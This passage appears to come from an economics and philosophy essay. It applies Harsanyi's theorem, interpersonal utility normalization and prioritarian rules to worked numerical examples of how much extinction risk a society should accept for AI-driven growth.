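(1 − p) × Σ aᵢAᵢ = Σ aᵢSᵢ.

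Replacing each Sᵢ by (1 − pᵢ)Aᵢ and rearranging gives

p = Σ aᵢAᵢpᵢ / Σ aᵢAᵢ.

Society's cutoff is therefore an average of individual cutoffs, with each person counted in proportion to aᵢAᵢ, their weight times their utility if AI succeeds.

Jones's second model gave cutoffs of 35%, 4.9% and 1.9% for γ values of 1.01, 2 and 3 when AI brings only faster growth. If three equal groups have these cutoffs, a status quo utility of 1 and equal weights in the sum of utilities, successful AI is worth 1/0.65 = 1.54 to the most tolerant group, 1.05 to the middle group and 1.02 to the most cautious one. Society's cutoff is then 1 − 3/3.61, or 16.9%, compared with a simple mean of 13.9% for the three cutoffs. It is higher because people with a high cutoff gain the most from successful AI on this scale, so their cutoffs count for more in society's cutoff. The most tolerant third of the population supplies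 43% of the total weight in that average. At a risk of 10%, society would go ahead although two of the three groups would refuse.

Assuming equal status quo utilities makes little difference here. In Jones's model, 2% growth without AI is worth somewhat more to people with nearly log utility than to the others. If we instead assume that the groups have the same utility today and use the model's own figures for life without AI, society's cutoff rises to 17.6%.

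The gap between society's cutoff and the mean of the individual cutoffs can be much wider. For a singularity that also halves mortality, the three cutoffs were 95%, 30% and 27%. Their mean is 51%, but the formula gives society a cutoff of about 87%. Successful AI would be worth 20 times the status quo to the most tolerant group and only about 1.4 times to the others, so the average value depends almost entirely on that one group. A utilitarian who believes that some people's utility rises almost without limit has to accept results like this one or find a reason to give those people less weight.

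### How long to run the AI

In Examples 1 and 2, society chooses how many years to use AI, with each year bringing 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction. If the three groups are weighted equally, society should continue as long as their combined gain from another year exceeds their combined expected loss.

In Example 1, where the groups differ in risk aversion, total utility at consumption c is 19.5 + log c − 1/c − 1/(2c²). Another year adds 0.1 × (1 + 1/c + 1/c²) to this total, but also brings an expected loss of 1% of it. The gain equals the expected loss when consumption has grown by 71%, which takes about 5.4 years and carries a total risk of 5.2%.

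In Example 2, the groups have the same γ of 2 but consume 0.5, 1 and 3. Let x be the factor by which everyone's consumption has grown. The poor group's utility falls short of its ceiling by 2/x, the middle group's by 1/x and the rich group's by 0.33/x, so total utility is 21 − 3.33/x. Society should stop when this equals 10 × 3.33/x, which happens when x is 1.75, after about 5.6 years, at a total risk of 5.4%.

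At these stopping points, the next year would bring each group the following, in thousandths of a unit of utility:

| Group | Gain from growth | Expected loss from extinction | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, γ = 1 | 100.0 | 65.4 | +34.6 |
| Example 1, γ = 2 | 58.5 | 64.1 | −5.6 |
| Example 1, γ = 3 | 34.3 | 63.3 | −29.0 |
| Example 2, consumption 0.5 | 114.5 | 58.5 | +56.0 |
| Example 2, consumption 1 | 57.3 | 64.3 | −7.0 |
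| Example 2, consumption 3 | 19.1 | 68.1 | −49.0 |

The two examples have similar totals but different distributions. In Example 1, 5.4 years of AI use leaves even the most cautious group almost exactly as well off, in expectation, as it would be without AI. In Example 2, the rich group would rather have no AI because AI lowers its expected utility from 6.67 to 6.44. Society still uses AI because the poor group's expected utility rises from 5 to 5.54.

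The result for Example 1 may seem surprisingly cautious. The three groups' ideal points are 40, 4.5 and 2.4 years, with a mean of 15.6, but the utilitarian choice is close to the lower two. The most tolerant group, which has log utility, has much more influence on the yes-or-no cutoff. We can measure the difference by comparing the results with and without that group. If society must accept or reject an offer of 55 times today's consumption, the two more cautious groups alone would have a joint cutoff of 11%. Including the log-utility group raises the cutoff to 23%, which is 43% of the way to that group's own cutoff of 40%. If society instead chooses a number of years, the two cautious groups alone would stop after 3.2 years. Including the log-utility group adds about two years, which is only 6% of the way to its ideal of 40.

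Each year of AI use adds 0.1 to the utility of the risk-tolerant group, which has log utility, however rich it has become. Over 40 years this comes to 4 units. If society must accept or reject all 40 years at once, it counts all 4 units together, alongside gains of 1 and 0.5 for the other groups. If it decides year by year, it counts only the next 0.1, which comes with an expected loss of at least 0.06. Meanwhile the other groups' gains shrink, but their expected losses do not. After ten years, another year would leave the log-utility group better off by 0.03 and the other two worse off by a combined 0.08. The prospect of great wealth in year 40 cannot justify year 11, because the years in between would hurt the other groups more than they would benefit the log-utility group.

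### Do the numbers measure well-being?

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, or how well people's lives go, but the theorem adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which economists construct from a person's ranking of lotteries. Sen objected that the theorem contains no independent notion of well-being that social welfare could be the sum of.

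This complaint matters in practice for AI. In the proof above, successful AI adds 4 units to the woman's utility and 1 to the man's because she would accept a 40% risk for it and he would accept 14%. This doesn't show that her life would improve four times as much as his. He may enjoy the money just as much but hate gambling with his life, and then adding their utilities would count his dislike of risk as a smaller benefit.

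In Weymark's more formal version, any numbers that put outcomes in the right order represent a person's preferences, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers are merely convenient for calculating expected values. Suppose that well-being is the square of these utilities, so that the man's status quo is worth 36 and successful AI is worth 49. Society still ranks outcomes the same way, but it is now adding up the square roots of people's well-being, which favours the worse off. Whether the theorem supports utilitarianism or a rival would then depend on which numbers one decides to call well-being.

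Harsanyi replied, in a passage Greaves quotes, that Sen would have society maximise a sum of these utilities while refusing to call them welfare, a "camouflage operation" with no evident purpose. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but his reply is right that Sen's objection doesn't change the ranking of policies. A society that meets the three conditions must still maximise a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whatever anyone calls them. But it loses a reason for equal weights, because "count everyone's well-being equally" no longer tells society how to weight numbers that may not measure well-being.

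Fleurbaey and Mongin try to answer the objection while granting Sen an independent notion of well-being. They imagine a utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and assume only that each person's well-being and utility put those outcomes in the same order. The utilitarian must also rank lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. By Harsanyi's theorem, this ranking must follow a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Total well-being and the weighted sum of utilities must therefore put all riskless outcomes in the same order, which is a severe restriction. Suppose two people's utilities were the squares of their well-being. Well-being levels of 1 and 3 have the same total as 2 and 2, so the utilitarian is indifferent, but the squares add up to 10 in the first case and 8 in the second. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that the two sums can agree everywhere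 only if each person's utility is the same as his or her well-being, apart from the choice of zero and unit.

A utilitarian who thinks that well-being differs from utility will run into trouble as soon as there is risk. The man whose well-being is the square of his utility refuses any risk above 14%, but a planner who maximises expected well-being would accept up to 27% on his behalf, because 1 − 36/49 is about 0.27. In a society of people like him, the planner would impose a 20% chance of extinction that everyone rejects. This seems a serious drawback of distinguishing well-being from utility.

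The proof requires that people's well-being can vary independently. Fleurbaey and Mongin say this is easy to assume when people consume private goods, since one can throw away one person's share without affecting the others. If all goods were public, no two people could be alike to a utilitarian. An AI catastrophe affects everyone at once, so the argument relies on outcomes such as the uneven payoff in the proof, where AI makes one person richer and another poorer.

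Greaves doubts that an independent notion of well-being ever existed. She compares the question to asking whether a package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. The answer depends on whether "twice as big" refers to the length of a side or to the volume, and ordinary usage does not settle which. She suggests that talk of one improvement being twice as large as another was similarly unsettled before decision theory, and that Harsanyi was entitled to settle it by tying well-being to choices under risk. On this view, Fleurbaey and Mongin's extra apparatus serves no purpose, because it presupposes the independent notion that is missing.

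Her conclusion is tentative, and she discusses some alternatives. If well-being is happiness, for instance, one might count the number of just distinguishable steps between two states of mind. But no such measure exists yet, and it might assign a large value to an improvement that nobody considers important. Someone who has to decide about AI now can hope to estimate only utilities based on risky choices. That is a reason for using them, though what they show as indifference to wealth may really be caution.

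### The impartial observer

Harsanyi also argued for adding up utilities without relying on the Pareto principle. In his argument, an observer has to choose a policy without knowing which member of society they will be, and has the same chance of being each one. The observer maximises expected utility and, when imagining life as a given person, adopts that person's ranking of lotteries. The observer therefore ranks policies by the sum of everyone's utilities, each multiplied by the same probability. An observer with a one-in-three chance of belonging to each group in Example 1 would run the AI for 5.4 years, if they also accept the scale on which all three groups have a utility of 6 today.

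The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment but concluded that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose whatever is best for the worst-off. Greaves notes that Rawls and Harsanyi differ over how to decide under uncertainty, and that only Harsanyi kept to standard decision theory.

### What remains open

Harsanyi's conditions require everyone to use the same probabilities, but people who argue about AI plainly do not. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, cite Philippe Mongin's proof that the theorem fails when beliefs differ. The theorem also does not cover people with lexicographic preferences, who refuse any added risk of extinction. A government could give such people a veto or ignore them, but it could not include their preferences in a sum of utilities.

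The theorem also assumes a fixed population. Extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives, and the theorem doesn't settle whether the people who might have lived belong in the sum. In Jones's first model, including them doesn't change the chosen duration as long as they are like present people, but it would if they were much richer or less tolerant of risk.

Above all, the theorem does not determine the weights. Greaves accepts this criticism of Harsanyi, and Fleurbaey and Mongin also arrive only at a weighted sum. The theorem can't determine them because each person's utilities come from that person's choices alone and have no common unit. Doubling all of the man's utilities in the proof and halving his weight would change nothing. With the three cutoffs of 35%, 4.9% and 1.9%, some set of positive weights will produce any social cutoff between 1.9% and 35%. Tripling the weight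 of the most cautious group lowers the cutoff from 16.9% to 11.5%. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) adds axioms that single out one set of weights, but those axioms are more open to dispute than the Pareto principle.

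## How can one person's stake be compared with another's?

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open because people's choices don't determine the zero or the unit of their utility functions. The woman in the first gamble had utilities of 0 for death, 6 for her present life and 6.5 for a life with twice the consumption. Doubling these numbers and adding 10 gives 10, 22 and 23, which leaves her cutoff at 7.7% and all her other choices unchanged. But in a sum with other people's utilities, she would count twice as much. The sum is therefore meaningful only after everyone's utilities are put on a common scale, a step called normalization.

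We need this step to compare stakes between people, but not within one person's life. On either set of numbers, doubling the woman's consumption gains her one-twelfth of what she would lose by dying. But as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, we can't tell from utility functions alone whether Alice prefers coffee to tea twice as strongly as Bob prefers beer to vodka.

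On a common scale, the intensity of a preference is the difference in utility between the two options. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, measure this difference in probabilities. They set the utility of each person's worst outcome at 0 and best outcome at 1. The utility of any other outcome is the probability of the best outcome that makes a gamble between the best and the worst equally good to that person. In the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, extinction was the worst outcome for both people and a 55-fold increase in consumption was the best. The woman with log utility finds her present life as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome, and the more cautious man finds his as good as one with an 86% chance. Her preference for successful AI over the status quo therefore has an intensity of 0.40 and his has an intensity of 0.14, the same values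 as their cutoffs.

### Making a dollar count the same

The scale in Example 1 makes an extra dollar today worth the same to all three groups. In general, this method divides each person's utility by the marginal utility of consumption at a reference level z:

uᵢ(c) / uᵢ′(z).

In Example 1, z is today's average consumption. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, defend the same method with z at a poverty line. They start from the principle that moving money from someone above the line to someone below it should never make society worse off, however risk-averse the two people are. A risk-averse person's marginal utility falls as they get richer, so if everyone has the same marginal utility at the line, anyone below it gains more from a dollar than anyone above it loses. They prove that, under Harsanyi's conditions, only this scale satisfies the principle. A stronger principle,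 which favours every transfer from a richer to a poorer person, is incompatible with the Pareto principle if people's risk aversion differs.

The result depends heavily on z. Society runs the AI for 10.7 years instead of 5.4 if z is half of today's average consumption, and for 3.5 years if z is twice the average. At half the average, marginal utility is 2 for the log-utility group, 4 for γ = 2 and 8 for γ = 3, so the method divides the cautious groups' utilities by larger numbers. This fits Fleurbaey and Zuber's aim of giving cautious people more priority when they are poor and less when they are comfortable. But the division also shrinks what these people stand to lose. The death of a person with γ = 3 would count a quarter as much as the death of a person with log utility, which is hard to defend in a decision about extinction.

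If each person's own income were the reference level, the rule would instead weight people by their dollars, as adding up willingness to pay does.

### Making the range count the same

Relative utilitarianism gives everyone the same distance from worst to best. It replaces each person's utility by

(uᵢ − worstᵢ) / (bestᵢ − worstᵢ)

and adds up the results. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule from weakened versions of the axioms that the economist Kenneth Arrow used to show that no voting rule is fully satisfactory. Karni and Weymark derive it by adding one condition to Harsanyi's. Suppose two people disagree about two prospects, everyone else is indifferent, and their opposing preferences have equal intensity on the 0–1 scale. Society should then be indifferent too. Karni and Weymark say openly that their scale is a moral judgement. It treats people as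 if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not.

Example 1 shows how the rule works. The table gives each group's expected utility from its best and worst policies, first when society may use AI for up to 40 years and then when the limit is ten.

| Group | Best, up to 40 years | Worst, up to 40 years | Range, up to 40 years | Range, up to 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 6.70 (40 years) | 6.00 (no AI) | 0.70 | 0.33 |
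| γ = 2 | 6.08 (4.5 years) | 4.68 (40 years) | 1.40 | 0.08 |
| γ = 3 | 6.04 (2.4 years) | 4.36 (40 years) | 1.69 | 0.22 |

Each group's weight is one divided by its range. With a limit of 40 years, the log-utility group gets twice the weight of the γ = 2 group and more than twice that of the γ = 3 group. The optimum rises from 5.4 to 8.7 years. The two cautious groups dislike 40 years of AI so much that their other preferences look mild by comparison.

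With a limit of ten years, the optimum falls to 4.6. The group with γ = 2 finds ten years almost as good as none, so its utility range is only 0.08. Rescaling that range to 1 gives the group four times the weight of the log-utility group, which brings the social optimum close to the γ = 2 group's ideal of 4.5 years.

### Options that nobody would choose

All three groups prefer 40 years of AI use to anything longer. Yet extending the list of options to 100 years would raise the optimum from 8.7 to 15.6 years. The extra options make the cautious groups' worst case much worse, which widens their ranges and so reduces their weights. A lobby that wanted more AI use could therefore get it by proposing longer options that no group would choose.

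This violates Arrow's axiom of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which society's choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens reply that if all we know is that one person prefers ten years to five and another prefers five to ten, we can't tell who cares more. We find out by comparing both options with others. Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's axiom mainly by dropping the requirement that society ignore changes in intensity.

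This reply justifies using other options but doesn't say which ones. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord recommend setting the scale once, across all the decisions that might ever arise. Resetting it for each decision can lead society to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If only two policies are available, everyone who isn't indifferent gives one of them 1 and the other 0, so the equal-range rule becomes a majority vote, which can produce this kind of cycle. A permanent scale also lets some decisions matter more to one person than to another. They accept the drawback that hardly anyone could work out where a particular policy falls on such a scale.

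Karni and Weymark's version suggests a more practical remedy for AI, because it takes the range over final outcomes instead of policies. Extinction is then everyone's worst outcome, and it is so much worse than the rest that the choice of best outcome matters less. Society's optimum is 5.2 years if the best outcome is the consumption that ten years of AI would bring, 4.6 years if it is the consumption from 40 years, and 4.0 years if it is the consumption from 100 years.

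On this scale, successful AI is worth 1 to everybody, so every cutoff counts equally and society's cutoff for a yes-or-no offer is the average of the individual cutoffs. For the three groups with cutoffs of 35%, 4.9% and 1.9%, society's cutoff is 13.9% instead of 16.9%. For the singularity that also halves mortality, it is 51% instead of 87%. In both cases the most tolerant group has a γ of 1.01, slightly above the value for log utility, so its utility has a ceiling even when consumption is infinite.

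*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, notes that every normalization depends on irrelevant options if it respects the Pareto principle and doesn't let one person dictate the result. Every such normalization also rewards lying. For example, under the equal-range rule with policies of up to 40 years, the log-utility group could pretend that anything short of 20 years was as bad as no AI at all, and that 20 years or more was as good as its favourite, 40. Society would then choose 20 years instead of 8.7.

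### Making the variance count the same

The range depends only on the best and worst options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prefer a measure that uses every option, so they divide each person's utility by its standard deviation across the options. They write mainly about how to weigh rival moral theories, but the mathematics is the same for people.

They argue for this method from the idea that everyone should have equal say. Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the sum. If each option is a dimension and a person's utilities are coordinates, the indifferent people all lie on the straight line where every coordinate is equal. A person's distance from that line measures how much say they have, and it is proportional to the standard deviation of their utilities, so making everyone's distance equal makes everyone's variance equal. The argument relies on ordinary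 straight-line distance. If distance instead means the largest gap on any single option, equal say requires equal ranges. A second argument, based on how much each theory would gain, by its own standards, from a little extra weight, also supports equal variance.

They also object that equal ranges give too much power to absolutists, who sort options into only acceptable and forbidden. Suppose some people object on principle to any AI use, to one year as much as to 40. With options from 0 to 40 years, society would give up AI entirely under the equal-range rule if such people made up more than about 11% of the population and the rest divided equally into the three groups of Example 1. But equal variance gives these absolutists even more power. If the options are whole numbers of years, only one of the 41 is acceptable to them, so their variance is small and their weight large, and about 6%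 of the population would be enough. Equal variance gives absolutists less power than equal ranges do only when they find a sizable share of the options acceptable.

| Common scale for Example 1 | Weights of γ = 1, 2 and 3 | Best period of AI use | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal dollar, at today's average consumption | 1 : 1 : 1 | 5.4 years | 5.2% |
| Equal dollar, at half that level | 1 : 0.5 : 0.25 | 10.7 years | 10.1% |
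| Equal range, policies up to 10 years | 1 : 4.1 : 1.5 | 4.6 years | 4.5% |
| Equal range, policies up to 40 years | 1 : 0.50 : 0.42 | 8.7 years | 8.3% |
| Equal range, policies up to 100 years | 1 : 0.23 : 0.22 | 15.6 years | 14.4% |
| Equal range, from extinction to 55-fold consumption | 1 : 1.4 : 1.5 | 4.6 years | 4.5% |
| Equal variance, policies up to 40 years | 1 : 0.46 : 0.38 | 9.3 years | 8.9% |

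### Imagining life with someone else's tastes

These formulas equalise a statistic but don't measure whose life goes better. Harsanyi wanted to compare the lives. His impartial observer has extended preferences, which rank combinations of circumstances and tastes, such as being a cautious person with average consumption or a risk-tolerant person with half as much. If the observer also ranks gambles over such lives, these rankings put everyone on one scale. Suppose an observer about to live as a member of the γ = 3 group would accept a 10% chance of death to live as a member of the log-utility group instead, with the same consumption. The γ = 3 life is then worth 5.4 if the log-utility life is worth 6, so the γ = 3 group's weight falls by a tenth and the optimum in Example 1 rises from 5.4 to 5.6 years.

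Harsanyi assumed that all observers would agree once they had imagined being other people. The legal scholar Matthew Adler accepts the general approach but sees gaps in Harsanyi's version. He tries to repair them in *Harsanyi 2.0* (Adler 2011) and revises the account again in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler 2014). Fleurbaey and Zuber explain that Adler's observer feels sympathy for other people instead of imagining being them. On the scale they attribute to Adler, the worst outcome is 0 and life at a poverty level is 1. If death is the worst outcome and the poverty level is half of today's average consumption, the optimum in Example 1 is 5.0 years.

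Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, think extended preferences make more sense than critics had supposed, but doubt that they can ground comparisons between people. Observers may disagree, and a cautious observer may well rate cautious lives more highly. Someone must then combine the observers' rankings, which raises the original problem again. Greaves and Lederman (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that a relative of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to this step, and they recommend combining the rankings in a way that violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Their approach therefore shares the equal-range rule's problem of depending on other options.

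### How far life is above death

When the population is fixed, adding the same number to all of one person's utilities, including the utility of death, changes no decision, so setting the utility of death to zero is harmless. The substantive assumption in Example 1 is that each person alive today loses six units of utility by dying, on a scale where an extra dollar is worth the same to everybody.

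Suppose the log-utility group would pay 50% more to avoid a small risk of death, so that its present life is nine units above death. Its own optimum falls from 40 years to ten, and society's falls from 5.4 years to 3.6. Society's optimum would also be 3.6 years if the γ = 3 group had the higher value of life instead, because the sum depends only on the total loss from extinction.

After this change, a planner can no longer count both everyone's dollars and everyone's lives equally, as in Example 1, and must choose between them. To value every life at six units again, the planner must multiply the utilities of the group with the higher value of life by two-thirds, which also gives that group's dollars less weight. Society's optimum is then 3.4 years if the rescaled group has log utility and 4.6 years if it has γ = 3. Counting lives equally gives no extra weight to people who especially want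 to stay alive, though it may sound fairer.

Fleurbaey and Zuber also compare populations of different sizes, so they instead set the zero at the level of consumption where adding one more person makes society neither better nor worse. This suits questions about who will be born, but it doesn't measure how much living people want to avoid death. If a planner treated extinction as if today's people had never existed, and set both the zero and the equal dollar at one-seventh of average consumption, society in Example 1 would run the AI for about 66 years, at a 48% risk of extinction.

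### When one person outweighs everyone else

If utility has no upper limit, one person's gain can exceed any finite loss to others. Suppose 100 people with γ = 2 and one person with γ = 0.5, all on the equal-dollar scale, face a gamble with a 20% risk of extinction. Even unlimited wealth can't raise the cautious people's utility above 7, so each of them loses at least 0.4 in expected utility. The other person's utility is 4 + 2√c, which has no upper limit. Once the prize is about 720 times today's consumption, that person's gain outweighs the other 100 people's losses. A person with log utility would need a prize of more than 10²² times today's consumption to outweigh them, so log utility causes this problem only in extreme cases such as Jones's singularity.

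Philosophers call such a person a utility monster. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord note that one reason to normalize is to limit a utility monster's influence, even if its preferences really are stronger than other people's. But giving everyone's utility the same range can leave some people with too little influence. Fleurbaey and Zuber observe that people who always want more consumption have no best outcome, so any upper end of the scale is arbitrary. If the range covers final outcomes and the highest possible consumption keeps rising, the weight of the log-utility group in Example 1 approaches zero, and society's optimum falls to the 3.2 years that the two cautious groups would choose without them.

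### Does caution show how well a life is going?

All these scales start from utilities that partly reflect how people feel about gambling. Two people with the same income, health and friends seem equally well off when nothing is at risk, even if one is more afraid of gambles. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, prove that this idea conflicts with two others that are just as attractive. The first is that a prospect is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every possible case. The second is that, for any given person, we should rank prospects as that person does.

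Two people both have today's average consumption, but one has γ = 2 and the other has log utility. Each is offered a gamble that doubles consumption but carries a 7.7% risk of death. If risk attitudes don't matter once the risk has resolved, the two are equally well off when the gamble succeeds and equally badly off when it fails. The gamble must then be equally good for both, as the status quo is. The person with γ = 2 is indifferent between the gamble and the status quo, so the person with log utility should be too. But that person strictly prefers the gamble, because they would accept any risk of death below 10.4%.

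One of the three ideas has to be dropped, and Fleurbaey and Zuber are least willing to drop the principle about every possible case. Without it, an evaluator could judge each prospect by the certain income its recipient would find equally good. A cautious person might value an even chance of $10,000 or $40,000 at $22,500, while someone who doesn't mind risk would value an even chance of $9,000 or $37,000 at $23,000. The evaluator would call the cautious person worse off today, knowing that he or she will end up better off whatever happens.

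Fleurbaey and Zuber find either of the other two sacrifices reasonable. An evaluator can treat risk aversion as a burden even when nothing is at risk, and choose a scale, such as the one in Example 1, on which cautious people are never better off than others with the same consumption. Alternatively, the evaluator can replace everyone's risk attitude with a common one. In Example 1 all three groups would then have the same utility function, and the result would depend entirely on the attitude chosen. Society would run the AI for 40 years with γ = 1, but for only 2.4 years with γ = 3. Fleurbaey and Zuber know of no theory that determines which attitude is reasonable. They suggest a weighted sum of people's actual utility functions as one possibility. Because incomes in Example 1 are equal, equal weights would bring the result back to 5.4 years.

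For a decision about extinction, keeping people's own attitudes seems safer than overriding them because of a theory that nobody has worked out yet.

### Robbins's doubt

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins denied that science could settle how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Karni and Weymark quote him as saying that the assumption of an equal capacity for satisfaction rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". They agree, but adopt the principle anyway. This is a fair answer for a government, which has to make ethical judgements in any case, but it will not persuade someone with different ethics.

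Refusing to compare people at all also has a drawback, because the Pareto principle alone can reject only policies that everybody would like to change in the same direction. In Example 1, it rules out using AI for less than 2.4 years or more than 40 years, but nothing in between.

Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, treats some comparisons between people as possible and others as impossible. We can be confident that a starving person is worse off than a healthy, comfortable one without being able to say exactly how much worse. Even rough comparisons narrow the choice considerably. Suppose we trust the scale of Example 1 only enough to say that no group should count more than twice as much as another. The optimum then lies between 4.2 and 8 years, with a total risk of about 4% to 8%.

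## Does priority for the worse off make society more cautious?

A utilitarian counts a unit of utility the same whoever receives it. A prioritarian gives it more weight the worse off the recipient is, usually by applying a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly, to each person's utility and adding up the results. If the function is the square root, raising someone's utility by one unit adds 0.24 to the social total if they start at 4, but 0.21 if they start at 5. People's utility functions already reflect the fact that an extra dollar is worth more to the poor, and the prioritarian's extra weight comes on top of that.

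Giving priority to the worse off can make society either more or less cautious about AI. Poor people have the most to gain from faster growth, so giving them priority is a reason to use AI for longer. But nobody ends up worse off than the victims of a catastrophe, and priority for them is a reason to use it less. The balance depends on whether society gives priority to people with bad prospects or to people who end up badly off.

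Prioritarians also need more information than utilitarians about how people's well-being compares. Adding the same positive number to all of one person's utilities doesn't change how the utilitarian sum ranks the options, but under a prioritarian rule it makes that person look better off and so lowers their priority. The calculations below use the scale from Examples 1 and 2, on which death is 0 and life at today's average consumption is 6 for everyone.

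### Three versions of the rule

Write φ for the concave function, uᵢ for person i's utility, n for the number of people and E for the expected value. Economists have applied φ to risky choices in three ways:

- **Ex ante prioritarianism** transforms each person's expected utility and adds up the results: Σ φ(E[uᵢ]).
- **Ex post prioritarianism** transforms each person's utility in every possible outcome, adds up over people, and then averages over outcomes: E[Σ φ(uᵢ)].
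- **The expected equally distributed equivalent**, or expected EDE, replaces each outcome with a single number, the utility that would be just as good for society if everybody had it. Society then averages these numbers over the outcomes: E[φ⁻¹((1/n) Σ φ(uᵢ))].

In Example 2, the three groups have utilities of 5, 6 and 6.67 today. With the square root, their EDE is 5.87, slightly below their mean of 5.89. The gap measures how much society loses from inequality.

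If everyone shares the same risk and has the same utilities as the woman in the first gamble (6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles, and 0 in a catastrophe), each person's cutoff is 7.7%. Society's cutoff is also 7.7% under both the ex ante rule and the expected EDE. The ex ante rule gives this result because the square root of each person's expected utility rises exactly when the expected utility does, and the expected EDE does so because the EDE equals the utility everyone shares when all are equal. Under the ex post rule, society accepts the risk only if (1 − p) × √6.5 is at least √6, which gives a cutoff of 3.9%. Nobody in this society is ever worse off than anybody else, so priority for the worse off should have no effect. The ex post rule still roughly halves the acceptable risk, because it gives priority to each person in the catastrophe over the same person if AI succeeds.

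### Ex post priority in the two examples

Suppose society raises each utility to the power a, where a lower a means more priority for the worse off and a = 1 is the utilitarian sum. A year of AI use raises a person's utility by a fraction g/v, where v is their value of a year of life, and so raises the transformed utility by about a × g/v. It also brings a chance δ of losing everything. Each group's part of the social total therefore peaks where

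v(c) = a × g/δ.

Since g/δ is 10 in both examples, a = 0.8 makes each group's part peak when v reaches 8 instead of 10. In Example 1, this happens after 20 years for γ = 1, 2.5 years for γ = 2 and 1.3 years for γ = 3, while the groups' ideal points are 40, 4.5 and 2.4 years. Society stops after 2.7 years, half as long as under the utilitarian sum.

With a = 0.7, society stops after 1.4 years, a year earlier than even the most cautious group would like. With a = 0.6 or less, it never starts, because v is already 6 today. Yet 2.4 years of AI use would raise everybody's expected utility from 6 to between 6.04 and 6.09. The ex post rule therefore violates the Pareto principle, even with only a moderate degree of priority. In Example 1, the violations begin when a falls below about 0.775.

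| Exponent a | Ex post, Example 1 | Ex post, Example 2 | Ex ante or expected EDE, Example 1 | Ex ante or expected EDE, Example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 5.4 years | 5.6 years | 5.4 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 (square root) | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 5.8 |

In Example 2, where the groups differ in consumption, ex post priority also shortens AI use, but by slightly less because the poor gain so much from growth. It does not violate the Pareto principle there because the rich group would prefer no AI at all.

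These results depend on setting the utility of death at zero. A prioritarian who judges whole lives would also count the years that victims had lived before the catastrophe. If everyone had already enjoyed as much utility as they have left, dying would leave them with a lifetime utility of 6 instead of 0, and surviving would leave them with 12. The ex post cutoff for the doubling of consumption would then be 6.6%, much closer to the 7.7% that people would accept for themselves.

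### Why the versions point in opposite directions

The ex ante rule and the expected EDE give the same answers in the table. Everyone survives with the same probability s, so a person's expected utility is s × u. Raising it to the power a gives sᵃ × uᵃ, and since sᵃ is the same for everyone, it factors out of the average. Taking the a-th root of the average then gives the expected EDE. The two rules would no longer match if people faced different risks, and might not match for functions other than powers.

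The ex post rule transforms u but not s. This is equivalent to using the ex ante rule with the annual risk divided by a. With a = 0.5, society acts as if a 1% risk were 2%, which is too high for AI use to begin in either example. The ex post rule therefore shifts weight towards the worse off, as the ex ante rule does, but it also exaggerates the danger, and the exaggeration matters far more in both examples.

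The shift in weight is small because people's utilities differ much less than their incomes. The rich group in Example 2 consumes six times as much as the poor group, but its utility is only a third higher. With the square root, a unit of utility for the poor counts 15% more than one for the rich. The optimum rises from 5.6 to 5.8 years because the poor want more growth than the others. In Example 1, the optimum falls from 5.4 to 5.3 years because the log-utility group, which has the highest utility once everyone becomes richer, loses some weight.

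Giving more and more priority to the worse off leads to maximin, which considers only the worst-off person. Ex ante, society then maximises the lowest expected utility. It would run the AI for 2.4 years in Example 1, the most cautious group's ideal point, and for 11.5 years in Example 2, the poorest group's ideal point. Maximising the expected EDE gives the same durations in the limit. But under the ex post rule, the worst-off people are those who die in a catastrophe, so no gain could justify any added chance of extinction, and society would never use AI.

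Maximin is also very sensitive to how we compare people's utilities. On the equal-range scale from extinction (0) to 55-fold consumption (1), the log-utility group has a utility of 0.60 today, against 0.86 and 0.92 for the others. It stays the worst off until everyone reaches 1, so ex ante maximin would choose that group's ideal of 40 years instead of 2.4. Because the choice of scale alone can change the result this much, maximin is a poor guide to decisions about extinction.

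### Which version should a prioritarian choose?

Fairness is one reason to prefer the ex ante rule, as Diamond argued in his objection to Harsanyi. If Ann and Bob both want a prize that only one can have, tossing a coin seems better than giving it to Ann. The ex ante rule ranks the coin toss higher because it equalises their expected utilities. The ex post rule ranks the two options equally, since one person wins and the other loses either way.

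Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, argues that the ex ante rule can be irrational. He imagines a change in climate that will either help cold regions and hurt hot ones or do the reverse. Both outcomes would be terrible, but if nobody knows which will happen, everyone's expected utility may be no lower than before, so the change counts as harmless under the rule.

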